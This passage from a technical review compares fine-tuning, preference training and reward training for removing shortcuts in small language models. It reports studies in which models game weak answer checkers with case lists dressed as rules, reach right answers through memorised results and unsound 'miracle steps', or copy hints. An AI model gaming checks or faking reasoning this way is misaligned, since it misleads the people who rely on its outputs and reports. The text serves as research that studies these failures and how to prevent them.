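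Setlur and colleagues prove that DPO leads to the same optimal model if both answers in each pair share their earlier steps, differ only in the next one, and occur in proportions set by the advantages. In this example, steps 1 and 2 would cancel out, and the model would learn only to prefer $95 to $80. Their practical method only approximates this, because the correct solution may begin differently from the wrong one. Correct early steps can then still become less likely.

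How well the method works also depends on when training on pairs begins. Setlur and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to find paths through graphs with two branches. Only the first move is hard, because the model has to work out which branch leads to the target. It can then copy the rest of the path from the question. During SFT, the model slowly memorised the first moves for its training graphs. Per-step DPO greatly improved accuracy on new graphs when it started from an early version of the model, but brought no improvement when it started from one that had memorised the training set. The later version answered the training questions correctly from memory, so the advantages computed on them no longer revealed a problem. Developers should therefore build preference pairs before the model memorises its SFT data, or use new questions.

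The eightfold gain is in the number of problems and doesn't account for the large amount of computation needed to generate continuations from every step. The training problems were also patterned on the same datasets that the test questions came from. The gain is good evidence that the 7-billion-parameter models learned more from each problem, but only the experiments with bad steps and graphs show that per-step pairs can remove a shortcut.

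### When only the better answers contain the cue

Preference pairs can also teach a shortcut. If 90% of the better answers in a dataset contain a date and none of the worse answers do, a model can lower its DPO loss just by writing more dates. In the 90% of pairs with this difference, the margin between the two answers can grow until the loss is close to zero. In the other 10%, neither answer contains a date, so both become less likely by about the same factor and the loss stays at 0.693. The average loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.069, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are correct.

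If only 10% of the better answers contain a date, the same habit lowers the average loss to 0.624. The gain is smaller, but the habit still never raises the loss, because no worse answer contains a date. As with contrast pairs, the fix is to balance the cue across both sides. If dates were added to the worse answers equally often, their effect would cancel out.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted cues of this kind in training data. They compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from answers individually marked as good or bad. With three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, nine datasets, and cues in either 10 or 90% of the examples, they produced 162 trained models. The table shows average accuracy with the cue in 10% and then in 90% of the examples:

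| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: certain words in correct solutions | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Maths: all answers between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Documents: certain words in correct answers | 46.6 → 46.9% | 30.5 → 30.7% | 31.1 → 30.6% |
| Documents: a date in correct answers | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
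| Documents: answer found late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
| Documents: correct response always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |

DPO and KTO were far ahead of SFT in mathematics and usually behind it on questions about documents. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods can be more robust in mathematics and that SFT does better when the model has to use a long context. The exception is the last row, where SFT lost most of its accuracy and fell behind both other methods. The third task, following instructions such as a limit on sentence length, provides little evidence about the methods, because nearly all models scored close to zero in two of its three settings.

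The lead in mathematics is poor evidence of resistance to shortcuts, because it was already more than 20 points when only 10% of the examples contained the cue and did not grow when 90% did. With the planted words, no method lost accuracy as the cue became more common, so the models relied little on the cue.

A simpler explanation is that DPO and KTO changed the models less. The Llama models had already learned to follow instructions and could solve many of these problems before this training. SFT used a learning rate almost seven times as high as DPO's and passed over the data three times instead of once. DPO's accuracy on documents also stayed between 28 and 31% whatever the cue. The study does not report the models' scores before this training, which would show how much of the difference comes from SFT making them worse at maths and better at answering from documents. Without this comparison,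 it is unclear whether switching from SFT to DPO would protect a model from a cue in its data.

### Contrasts between reasoning steps

A model can write out correct steps and still take a shortcut when it answers. In the toy task, it might write "6 + 2 = 8" and then base its answer on the 6 alone. Ordinary contrast pairs penalise this only indirectly, because they change the question and the written steps together. A more direct test keeps the question the same and changes only the steps. If "6 + 2 = 8" becomes "6 + 2 = 12", a model that uses its written sum should switch from no to yes, while a model that looks only at the 6 won't change its answer.

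*Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) turns this idea into a training method for small models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. It uses counterfactual reasoning steps, which are steps altered so that they no longer support the original answer, as negative examples. A model that gives the same answer whatever the steps say then has a higher training loss. To measure whether the written reasoning reflects the model's behaviour, the study has a second model predict the first one's answers, and calculates

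accuracy with question and reasoning − accuracy with question alone

If the second model predicts 60% of the answers from the questions and 85% when it also sees the reasoning, the score is 25 points.

This kind of training is also risky for small models, which make many mistakes in their steps. If a model always follows its written reasoning, a wrong sum will lead to a wrong answer, even where the shortcut would have been right. Developers therefore need to train the model to write correct steps as well as to base its answer on them, for example with pairs built around the first pit.

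## The case for reward signals

Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward needs only questions and a program that checks final answers, whereas contrastive data needs someone to edit questions or find better and worse answers. The model attempts each question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Process rewards give finer guidance but require a reliable way to judge each step.

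### One update, step by step

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict how well an attempt will do and favours attempts that beat the prediction. GRPO saves the cost of the second model by comparing attempts at the same question with each other. One update works as follows:

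1. The model writes a group of G answers to a question x, sampling at random so that they differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / sd.
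5. It changes the weights in the direction Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ|x), which raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero, so a rare success gets a large weight:

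| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the full objective, which also limits how much the model changes. The objective gives no further reward for shifting a token's probability beyond a set range, often 20%, and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

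If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of zero, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The rewards for this question therefore don't change the weights. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group. A group with eight correct answers has no effect either.

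### What rewards do to a shortcut

Supporters of reward training make three arguments. First, the model learns from its own attempts, so training corrects the mistakes it actually makes. Second, procedures that fail become less likely, whereas SFT never shows the model a failure. Third, the model doesn't have to imitate any particular wording. For 6 + 2 in the toy task, one solution might be "6 + 2 = 8, so no" and another "6 needs 4 more to reach 10, and 2 is too small, so no". SFT on the first solution treats the second as a series of errors, while an outcome reward gives both the same advantage.

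The toy task also shows how this could remove a shortcut. Suppose a model looks only at the first number, a, in three-quarters of its attempts and adds the two numbers in the rest. On 7 + 6, both procedures give the right answer, so all eight attempts succeed and the weights don't change. On 3 + 9, only the attempts that add succeed, an average of two in eight, so training makes adding more likely and the shortcut less likely. If the shortcut gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 training questions, all of the training signal comes from the other 50.

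This has three limits. If the model always uses the shortcut, every group is all correct or all wrong, and training cannot start. If the shortcut works on every training question, no group penalises it. Finally, the intended procedure must get a higher average reward than the shortcut, which is a problem for small models because they make many mistakes. A model that adds correctly only 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.90 by adding and 0.95 by looking at *a* alone, so training would favour the shortcut.

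Outcome rewards are also imprecise, because every token in a solution gets the same advantage. When a solution reaches the right answer despite a bad step, training makes that step more likely too. Per-step preference pairs address this problem.

### Cards and street directions

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison of SFT and reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which is somewhat larger than a small model, with SFT. They then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal computation for each.

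One task was the make-24 card game that Lin, Sang and colleagues also used, with jacks, queens and kings counting as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. In training it chose moves such as "north" and "southeast", and in the test it chose moves such as "left" and "slightly right". The prompt always stated the current rule. The table shows results under the changed rules, as success rates for the cards and accuracy per step for navigation:

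| Task | After first SFT | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning also did better when the pictures changed instead of the rule. Training on black suits raised the success rate on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement learning and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT.

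As with the move names in Sokoban, the model could ignore the stated rule in training without doing any worse, whichever method it was trained with. The results may differ because SFT keeps raising the probability of the old moves even when the model already chooses them correctly, while reinforcement learning has less effect on what the model already does well. The advantages it computes shrink towards zero once the model succeeds as often as expected.

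The results for cards are weaker than the title suggests. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed on 85% of hands under the new rule, even though a checking program commented on each attempt and let the model revise its answer. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten checks, but by only 0.48 points with one. Much of the gain on cards therefore depended on feedback that ordinary GRPO training does not provide.

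Reinforcement learning also needed SFT first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer, and no run improved. But when Chu and colleagues started from a heavily trained SFT model, reinforcement learning couldn't restore its accuracy under the new rule, and the model kept applying the old one.

### From code to word problems

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a procedure learned on one kind of problem carries over to others. In one of its word problems, catering trays cost $68 each, with a 14% discount and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88 in total, and the model must find the cost of eleven. To do so, it has to work out the fee ($0.50) from the first total and then use it to calculate the new one ($648.78). Much of the difficulty comes from the hidden number.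 Qwen2.5-7B solved 60.4% of such problems when the text stated the fee and 39.0% when it did not.

All the training questions were about short Python functions with if–else branches. Each question gave the function, one input and its output, but hid a number that the function also used. The model had to give the output for a different input. Vashishtha and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, either with SFT on solutions by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model or with GRPO, which rewarded only a fully correct answer. The table shows the share of fully correct answers before training, after SFT and after reinforcement learning (RL):

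| Test | 1.5B: before / SFT / RL | 3B: before / SFT / RL | 7B: before / SFT / RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of function | 5.3 / 44.4 / 20.2% | 11.8 / 53.2 / 55.2% | 13.9 / 59.0 / 67.8% |
| Longer if–else functions | 12.8 / 32.0 / 39.6% | 16.7 / 34.7 / 39.3% | 28.2 / 41.7 / 58.3% |
| Several hidden numbers | 7.4 / 20.7 / 25.2% | 11.1 / 21.6 / 35.9% | 17.9 / 23.3 / 36.3% |
| While loops | 0.8 / 2.4 / 4.2% | 2.7 / 2.2 / 10.5% | 3.3 / 2.1 / 8.1% |

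Reinforcement learning did better than SFT on every unfamiliar kind of function. Vashishtha and colleagues also report that it improved all three models on the word problems, while SFT did not. They exaggerate in their abstract when they describe SFT as lowering accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. SFT clearly helped on two of the three kinds of unfamiliar function, and its losses on the third, while loops, were about a point.

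The solutions help explain the difference. When functions became more complicated, the SFT models often stopped working backwards. They tried every possible value of the hidden number, assumed one ("assume r = 3"), or got lost in needless special cases. According to the language model that rated the solutions, the reinforcement-learning models more often kept to the right plan but made arithmetic mistakes. Keeping to the plan is relatively direct evidence that they had learned the procedure, and the arithmetic mistakes explain why their scores on while loops stayed so low. The SFT models' teacher scored 63.1% on while loops, so it had a working method that the SFT models did not learn from its if–else solutions.

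Reinforcement learning got more training than SFT, which could explain some of its advantage. SFT went through 5,500 solutions twice, while reinforcement learning ran for 1,500 steps with 16 questions per step and 24 attempts at each, or 576,000 attempts in total.

### Training only on false theorems

A third comparison uses training data with an obvious shortcut. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) took true theorems from undergraduate mathematics and removed one condition from each. They kept 4,707 of the resulting false statements and built a program for each one to check proposed counterexamples. The model could either give a counterexample or answer NONE. Every statement in training was false, so a model could learn never to answer NONE.

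Zouak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with SFT on 1,000 of these statements, then continued from the same LoRA adapter with GRPO on 3,506 others. They used two rewards. The outcome-only reward gave 1 point if the counterexample made the theorem's conclusion false, and the partial-credit reward also gave points for meeting the theorem's remaining conditions. They then tested the models on 201 new false statements and on 347 true theorems:

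| Model | Valid counterexamples to false statements | True theorems recognised | True theorems recognised, asked "true or false?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| SFT | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| SFT, then partial-credit reward | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| SFT, then outcome-only reward | 50% | 65% | 84% |

SFT taught the model to "disprove" everything. When asked directly, it called 70% of the true theorems false. The collapse to 0% occurred in all four Qwen training runs and in both runs with a second model, Gemma 3 4B.

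Surprisingly, the outcome-only reward repaired this, even though reinforcement learning also used only false statements and never rewarded the model for recognising a true one. Answering NONE scored 0, the same as a wrong counterexample, while an expression that Python could not evaluate scored −1. This penalty probably gave the model a reason to prefer NONE, since the equal scores that Zouak and colleagues emphasise would not do so alone. If a model has a 5% chance of finding a counterexample and an 18% chance of writing a broken expression, trying scores −0.13 on average, compared with 0 for answering NONE.

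With partial credit, NONE scored −0.20, while even a wrong counterexample scored at least 0.10 if Python could evaluate it. The model trained this way answered NONE on only 2% of the false statements, compared with 10% for the outcome-only model. The outcome-only model also recognised 65% of the true theorems, so it could apparently tell them from false statements and had not simply learned to give up more often. The original model probably had this ability before SFT suppressed it.

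Whether the trained model is better than the original depends on the scoring. The original model often ran out of space before it gave a verdict, and the main results count this as a failure. Under a looser rule that accepts the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text, the original model scored 86% and the outcome-only model 69%. The SFT model scored 0% under both rules. Reinforcement learning clearly repaired damage from SFT, but it may not have improved on the original model.

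The outcome-only reward also had a loophole, since it did not check whether a counterexample met the theorem's remaining conditions. In the test, 59% of the model's answers made the conclusion false, but only 50% were valid counterexamples. Zouak and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, adding true theorems to the SFT data.

### When no attempt succeeds

All three comparisons used models that sometimes succeeded before reinforcement learning began. Small models often do not succeed at all on hard questions, and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) counts the resulting stall in training among the fundamental limitations of outcome rewards. More attempts help, but the compute needed rises quickly. A model that solves a question 2% of the time needs about 114 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

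Low initial accuracy doesn't always prevent learning, though. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions with a search tool, without any solutions from a larger model. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks, six of them not used in training, rose from 9.2% to between 27.1% and 30.7%, depending on the reward. If the model had a 9.2% chance of answering each training question correctly, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one correct answer 54% of the time, so many groups would still be useful for training.

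The reward that accepted only exact matches did worst in all three runs, even on exact-match accuracy. The better rewards gave partial credit for answers that shared words with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Danube", "River Danube" scores 0 for an exact match but 0.67 on F1, the usual measure of word overlap. With partial credit, a group with no exact match can still contain answers with different rewards, so its advantages aren't all zero. The study suggests this explanation but doesn't establish it, and the results cover just one model and one training set.

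Partial credit helped here but did harm in the counterexample study, plausibly because the two studies gave points for different things. An answer that shares words with the correct one is usually close to it, but a false counterexample can meet all of a theorem's conditions and still be worthless. Developers who use partial credit to get a small model started therefore need to check that wrong answers cannot receive much of it.

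### Copying a stronger model instead

Another objection is that small models learn more from a stronger model's solutions than from their own attempts. In DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, training a smaller model on R1's solutions (distillation) gave better results than applying large-scale reinforcement learning to that model directly. Distillation avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt fails, because the student can learn from a good solution it would never have found itself.

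Vashishtha and colleagues' results suggest that whether distillation or reinforcement learning works better can depend on the test. With their 1.5-billion-parameter model, distillation was far ahead on familiar functions but behind on longer ones. With the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, reinforcement learning was ahead on both. High scores after distillation are therefore weak evidence against a shortcut unless the test changes something the shortcut relies on. Distillation can also make small models worse, as it did for the smallest models that Luo and colleagues trained on R1's long solutions.

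Developers can also combine the two methods, with a short round of distillation before reinforcement learning.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, question whether outcome rewards teach models anything new. Their measure is pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, then

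pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's chance of solving one question from 2% to 90% but lowers its chance on another from 1% to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 1.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each question, the original model has a 99.4% chance of solving the first at least once and a 92.4% chance of solving the second, while the trained model would solve only the first. Average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

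Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with models that included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. The original models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, while distillation can add new ones.

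In a small check on GSM8K, lucky guesses were not the main explanation for the original model's success on hard questions. A wrong solution can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest questions that the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Cai and colleagues confirm the finding for ordinary reinforcement learning, which lowered average pass@256 on maths problems by 0.5 points across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then added help from a teacher in three rounds. In each round, they sampled up to 256 attempts per problem to find those the model could barely solve or could not solve at all. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied GRPO to a range of problems suited to its current level. This raised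 average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models.

The gain is large for so few teacher solutions, but it doesn't show that rewards alone can create a new ability, because the teacher supplied solutions in every round. Other researchers are more optimistic about rewards alone. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did expand the range of problems a model could solve, and studies in which grading the reasoning as well as the answer led to improvements.

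Yue and colleagues' conclusion does less damage to the case for reward signals when the goal is to remove a shortcut. A model that adds the two numbers in a quarter of its attempts already has the ability it needs and only has to use it every time. Outcome rewards seem to be best at making an existing procedure more reliable in this way. Before training, a developer can sample the model many times on questions where the shortcut fails and read the solutions that reach the right answer. If some of them are sound, reinforcement learning can make that reasoning more frequent, but if none are, the model first needs worked solutions or easier questions.

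## Whether rewards create shortcuts of their own

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a model gets the same reward whether it works out the answer, recalls it, guesses it or exploits a weak checking program. As in the toy task, training favours whichever method succeeds more often, so a model that recalls answers more reliably than it works them out will come to rely on recall.

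Researchers disagree about how to fix this. If the questions or the checking program are at fault, developers can repair them and keep the outcome reward. If the problem is rewarding only the answers, they also need to reward the steps.

### Gains from random rewards

Earlier studies found that Qwen2.5 models improved on standard maths benchmarks even when trained with random or incorrect rewards, while Llama 3.1 8B gained little or nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers two explanations. Qwen2.5 might be so good at maths that almost any training helps it, or it might have seen the benchmark questions during pretraining and be recalling the answers.

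To test for recall, they showed each model the first 60% of a question and let it continue. They used MATH-500, an old benchmark, and a version of LiveMathBench that came out after Qwen2.5:

| Model | MATH-500: rest of question reproduced exactly | MATH-500: right answer | LiveMathBench: rest of question reproduced exactly | LiveMathBench: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
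| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen had clearly seen many of the MATH-500 questions. Wu and colleagues then wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that builds arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Accurate rewards steadily improved the model, beyond what they took to be the best the original could do. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

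They conclude that the gains from random rewards on MATH-500 came from memorised answers. The tests with partial questions are strong evidence for this, but the comparison with RandomCalculation changes the type of problem as well as its novelty. Some of the improvement during training was also just adaptation to the official chat template, because the untuned Qwen models did much worse when questions were put in that template. Memorisation and adaptation to a template are not better reasoning, but these findings are not evidence against accurate rewards on new questions.

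### Tracing recall to particular layers

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with such uninformative or wrong rewards. It tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is low when a model predicts a text well. During training with incorrect rewards, the model's perplexity on MATH-500 fell for the answers but rose for the full text of question and answer. In Llama and OLMo, another family of open models, it rose for both.

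They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and counted how many right answers this restored. Feed-forward layers restored more than attention did, and the results suggested that recall is triggered in layers 18 to 20. To check this, they put the original feed-forward weights back into those three layers of the trained model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked and from 88% to 72% on leaked questions from a second benchmark, but did not change on LiveMathBench. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same replacement cut right answers on 38 leaked questions from 15 to 1.

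The original 7-billion-parameter model already scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 questions, so the three layers account for 12 of the 20 points gained in training. That baseline is surprisingly high, because Yan and colleagues define leaked questions as ones the model got wrong before training. Which questions count as leaked probably depends on how they prompted and sampled the model.

A more selective test suggests a smaller role for these layers. Yan and colleagues trained a detector for leaked questions and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 whenever it fired. The model then got 19 wrong out of 128 MATH-500 questions it had learned to answer during training. The detector did not fire on any of 130 questions from two recent benchmarks. The model's correct answers to the other 109 MATH-500 questions may rely on recall elsewhere in the network, or on something other than recall. Yan and colleagues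 limit their claim to the Qwen family.

### Made-up derivations and the HIPPO method

Developers are more likely to make the mistake of giving accurate rewards for questions the model has already seen than to train with random rewards on purpose. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, recreated this situation with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They chose about 5,000 maths and 5,000 medical questions that the models usually got wrong, and fine-tuned the models on them, with worked explanations for 20% of the data and only the answers for the rest. They then applied reinforcement learning to the same questions. Among medical responses with the right answer, a strong judge model rated the explanations worse after reinforcement learning than before it.

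Their remedy, Hint-Injected Pairwise Policy Optimization (HIPPO), uses the shortcut as a standard of comparison. The method has four steps:

1. The model attempts a question in the normal way.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes further solutions with the correct answer inserted in the prompt. These imitate a model that knows the answer and invents a justification.
3. A judge model compares the normal solution with each hinted one.
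4. The normal solution earns an extra reward if it wins more than half of the comparisons.

The mathematical argument starts from the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Lin, Zhang and Feng want normal solutions to differ from those of a model that relies on recall. The divergence itself has no upper limit and is hard to optimise, but it satisfies

D ≥ 2(W − ½)²

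where W is the share of comparisons that the normal solutions win. A win rate of 80%, for instance, guarantees a divergence of at least 0.18 nats. The bound holds for any judge that gives consistent verdicts when the order is reversed, including one that simply prefers tidier writing. Whether the difference lies in the reasoning therefore depends on the judge.

The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B. The "separate scorer" is a process reward from a model that rates each solution on its own:

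| Training | Maths and general questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Outcome reward | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| Separate scorer | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| HIPPO | 55.5% | 55.4% |

HIPPO beat the plain outcome reward by only 1.5 and 2.4 points. The separate scorer did worse than the outcome reward, probably because small models are poor at judging a solution in isolation. Qwen2.5-7B classified single solutions correctly only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. When it compared each solution with a hinted one, it ranked good solutions above bad ones about 73% of the time.

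The evidence that reinforcement learning turned reasoning into rationalisation is weaker. Lin, Zhang and Feng compared the model's total loss when the reasoning came before the answer with its loss when the answer came first. On the overlapping maths questions, the advantage of putting the reasoning first fell from 14.8 to 6.1 after SFT and to 0.9 after reinforcement learning. They infer that about half of the answers now came first, but an average near zero doesn't establish such a split. The advantage also fell on MATH-500, their uncontaminated comparison, from 13.7 to 4.3. But MATH-500 isn't clean for this model either, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21% of its questions word for word when given the first 60% of each.

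Hints can also create a shortcut if they stay in the prompt during training. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), a model that always received the full hint quickly earned high rewards by copying the answer in a few tokens, then did worse in tests without the hint. The paper proposes giving hints only after the model has failed.

### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

A model can exploit the checking program even on new questions. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied puzzles in which some trains go east and others west, and the model must write a rule that explains why, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. A model can pass this test without finding any pattern, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west and so on.

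Helff and colleagues catch this by renaming the trains and cars before checking. The rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano submitted 368 answers that passed the simple check but failed the renamed one, while GPT-5 submitted 4. Some of these answers were lists made to look like rules, for example by naming one particular car from each eastbound train.

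With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts but also solved more puzzles properly. It submitted no shortcut answers at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high, while the share of puzzles it solved properly rose from 55% at low effort to 80% at high.

Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reward training because none of the models trained without outcome rewards showed it. The comparison is imprecise because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo 3 models trained with rewards also produced no lists, although a version with longer reward training produced 13.

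Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the simple checker, the reward from the simple check and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. The weak checker had therefore caused the shortcut, and a stricter outcome reward was enough to prevent it. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, in which a program can test the rule itself. In most maths problems, the answer is a single number, and renaming cannot show how the model reached it.

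### Does rewarding steps rule out shortcuts?

Chen and colleagues, whose first two theorems concern screening and coverage, offer a third in support of process rewards. They treat a solution as a series of steps Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T, each with a reward R_t that is 1 if the step passes a check. Training is supposed to maximise

Σₜ I(Zₜ; Rₜ)

the total information that the steps carry about their rewards. Theorem 3 states that if a shortcut cannot produce steps that all pass, no model that is optimal under the process reward relies on that shortcut.

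The "if" clause assumes almost the whole conclusion. A reward for passing every check favours models that pass over models that fail. Chen and colleagues still need to prove that shortcuts fail the checks, but they argue only that a simple shortcut lacks the information to write a coherent derivation. That is plausible for a rule that ignores b in the toy task, because the rule cannot compute the sum without b, but much less plausible for a model that has memorised an answer and can write fluent mathematics around it. They allow for imperfect checkers only if the checker and the model do not share the same weaknesses, which again assumes that the checker will catch the shortcut.

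The formula would also give a perfect reasoner the lowest possible score. If every step of a model's solutions passes, the reward never varies, so the steps carry no information about it and the sum is zero. The proof avoids this by switching to a different objective, the log probability that each step passes.

Their experiment used 472 problems from the MATH dataset, which a language model rewrote under altered rules. If addition comes before multiplication, for example, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. The table gives accuracy under normal and altered rules, averaged over five runs:

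| Model | Outcome supervision: normal / altered | Process supervision: normal / altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.0 / 38.1% | 69.9 / 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 / 43.6% | 81.1 / 73.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.4 / 22.0% | 47.8 / 36.8% |

Process supervision made little difference under normal rules but a very large difference under altered rules. Models trained with outcome supervision often restated the altered rule correctly but still calculated in the usual order.

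It is unclear what produced these results, which would otherwise be the best for process rewards in small models. Chen and colleagues name the software they used but do not describe the training data, the reward model or the training algorithm. If only the process-supervised models practised on altered rules, the difference could come from the data. Until someone repeats the comparison with a documented procedure, it gives little indication of how much rewarding steps would help.

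### A marking scheme for each problem

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe their training in much more detail in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They began with right answers reached by unsound reasoning. In some solutions, the model checked a claim for one number and concluded that it was true for all numbers. Others contained what they call a miracle step, in which a failing derivation suddenly reaches the correct result.

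Memorised answers are a likely source of miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most probable responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, and for 63% of those with other kinds of unsound solution. Most of the answers were integers up to 999 or algebraic expressions, which are hard to guess. They acknowledge that the link with memorisation is only a correlation.

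As a remedy, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, write a rubric for each problem that listed what a sound solution must establish, whatever method it used. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric. They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 maths problems, once with an outcome reward and once with the rubric score instead.

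Mang and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 maths competition and measured the share of problems for which at least one attempt had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The share was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward. When only the answer had to be correct, the shares were 57.9% and 83.9%. Across their tests, solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

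This is good evidence that rewarding steps can reduce a shortcut in a small model, but it is less clear how much the rubrics themselves contributed. Gemini also scored the examples that trained the scorer, so the rubric-trained model received guidance from a much stronger model, while the outcome-trained model did not. Gemini judged the test solutions too, although comparisons with human experts found high agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

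### Rewards for declining to answer

Guessing needs a different remedy. If a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero, a model loses nothing by guessing and sometimes earns a reward. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to answer questions from supplied documents and to respond "no result" when the documents did not contain the answer. Correct responses, including correct refusals, earned a bonus, and all others received an equal penalty.

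A second version added a relevance reward. A ranking model scored how relevant the model's reasoning was to the question, then subtracted the score of the most relevant document. The reasoning could earn a positive reward only by being more relevant than any single document, which was meant to encourage the model to combine several. The table shows averages over four datasets:

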